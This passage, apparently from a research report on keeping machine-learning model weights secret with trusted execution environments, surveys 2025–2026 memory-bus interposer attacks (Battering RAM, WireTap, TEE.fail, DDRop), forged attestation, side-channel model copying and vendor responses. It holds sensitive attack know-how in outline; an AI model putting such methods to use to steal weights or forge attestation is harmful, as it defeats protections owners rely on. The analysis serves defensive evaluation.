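Each two-class copy came from a single run of the protected network. With ten classes, the attacker needs at least ten runs, one per class. Yuan and colleagues report accuracies of 77% to 97% across all their tests with one copy per two-class task.

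These results do not show that someone could copy a large commercial model this way. The tasks had at most ten classes. The researchers simulated the recording tool for every network except the vision transformer, because the real tool did not work with AMD's current firmware. They hid only the transformer's attention layers, so they recovered only those.

Some of the recovered skill may also come from the images rather than the weights, because a record depends on both. Each substitute learns to recognise the class of the image the network was processing when the record was made. *CipherSteal* (2025) uses the same kind of leak to recover a network's inputs.

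On AMD's earlier chips, the hypervisor could read the ciphertext with ordinary software. AMD has since added a feature to its Zen 5 server processors called Ciphertext Hiding that prevents this, but it does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext as it travels to the memory chips.

### Devices on the memory bus

In 2025, two research groups showed that such physical attacks no longer need an expensive laboratory. Earlier estimates put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The new attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker must also control the operating system or hypervisor, as the machine's owner already does.

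| Attack | Memory type | Cost of parts | Protection affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Read and changed SGX enclave memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation keys and, on AMD, a program's signing keys |
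| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Read a TDX virtual machine's memory and forged its own attestation |

WireTap and TEE.fail read encrypted memory traffic without changing it. Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker who knows some of the values that a program writes can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts, then use it to identify a secret value when the program uses it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built their device from second-hand electronics. They slowed the memory down so that old equipment could keep up. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes.

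Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report claiming that any program was running in SGX or TDX when it was actually running on a computer with no protection.

They also bypassed Nvidia's attestation without attacking a GPU. They combined a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report from another computer, which let them run programs outside any TEE while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential mode. A key broker that accepted this evidence would release a model's weights to an unprotected machine.

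Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory. Battering RAM redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says that Battering RAM gets around the software fixes Intel and AMD issued for BadRAM, the team's earlier attack of this kind.

DDRop drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to corrupt the tables that map a TDX virtual machine's memory. They could then switch another virtual machine into debugging mode and read its contents. They could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite its measurement with that of a trusted program, so that it passed attestation.

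### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute that these attacks work, but say their products were never meant to withstand them. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It says it has stated this since 2021 and does not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the newer attack of that name, which affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD (2025) says it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

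A mode on Intel's newest Xeons partly defends against attacks that alter memory by adding a cryptographic check to each block. Intel recommends the mode and says it gives additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would stop DDRop from reading another virtual machine's memory but not from forging an attestation for the attacker's own virtual machine. It also does not address TEE.fail, because it does not make the encryption less predictable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption of existing processors through microcode.

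The remaining defence is to control where the processors are. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify a machine is in a secure data centre, or that accept only processors on an approved list. Intel likewise suggests that server owners prove during attestation which machines they control. These measures also limit the damage from a stolen key, because a provider would reject a report from an unknown machine even if its signature were valid.

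### A customer's computer and a guarded data centre

A cloud operator can lock its server rooms, record who enters and inspect its machines. Its customers can demand audits, and it would probably lose business if it were caught stealing a model. These measures make it harder for an outsider or a single dishonest employee to attach an interposer, but they do not remove the risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians, tampering during delivery and access ordered by law enforcement. Their device takes only minutes to install, and the attacker can then do everything else through software.

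Guards also don't protect customers from an operator who decides to attack them. TEEs were originally meant to let customers use a machine without trusting its operator. If a TEE's security depends on restricting physical access, customers have to trust the operator at least to restrict it.

MLCapsule and eNNclave lack even this protection, because the suspected attacker owns the machine. A customer can open the case, replace the operating system and attack the enclave for months without anyone noticing. They can also buy a second machine to practise on. A list of approved processors does not help, because the processors on it belong to the customers the provider wants to guard against.

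Forged attestation is especially damaging here because the provider cannot take back weights it has already sent. MLCapsule's secrecy proof assumes that the chance of forging an attestation is negligible, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge one every time and receive the weights encrypted with a key the attacker controls. The provider can reject the stolen key only once it learns of the theft. If the provider accepts attestations from any genuine processor, an attacker needs to break only one, which could belong to someone else.

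The 2025 devices may not work on the computers used to test MLCapsule and eNNclave. Intel says WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon servers, and the older desktop chips have stronger memory encryption. But those desktops have the processor flaws described above, and their owners can watch memory accesses with software alone.

Confidential GPUs on customers' premises have the same problem, despite being newer hardware. A provider that installs its model in a customer's data centre may be able to rely on a contract and inspections, but the customer still has physical control of the hardware. The provider gets the full benefit of guards and audits only when it runs the servers itself or rents them from an operator it trusts more than it trusts its customers.

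### The end of SGX on desktop processors

Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, starting with the eleventh and twelfth generations of its Core line, according to Unmitigated Risk. The essay attributes the decision partly to weak demand. Desktops had mainly used SGX for copy protection, for example for Ultra HD Blu-ray films, where an enclave hides the film's key from the viewer.

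MLCapsule has the same purpose, but it protects a model instead of a film. According to the same essay, attackers had little reason to break SGX on a desktop because they would gain only one key or one film. A valuable model would give them a much stronger reason.

The tests of MLCapsule, eNNclave, TEESlice and Amulet all used Core processors from the sixth to the tenth generation. A provider could still run these designs on computers with such processors, but the number of those computers will only shrink. Intel also warns that products past the end of their servicing period may stop receiving security updates, so the next flaw like Foreshadow might go unpatched on them.

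In principle, the designs do not depend on SGX. Hanzlik and colleagues define MLCapsule for any hardware that can isolate a program, attest to it and seal its data. A provider could move it to a customer's Xeon server, where the larger enclave memory would also remove the need to load one layer at a time. But the customer would own the type of machine that WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop attack.
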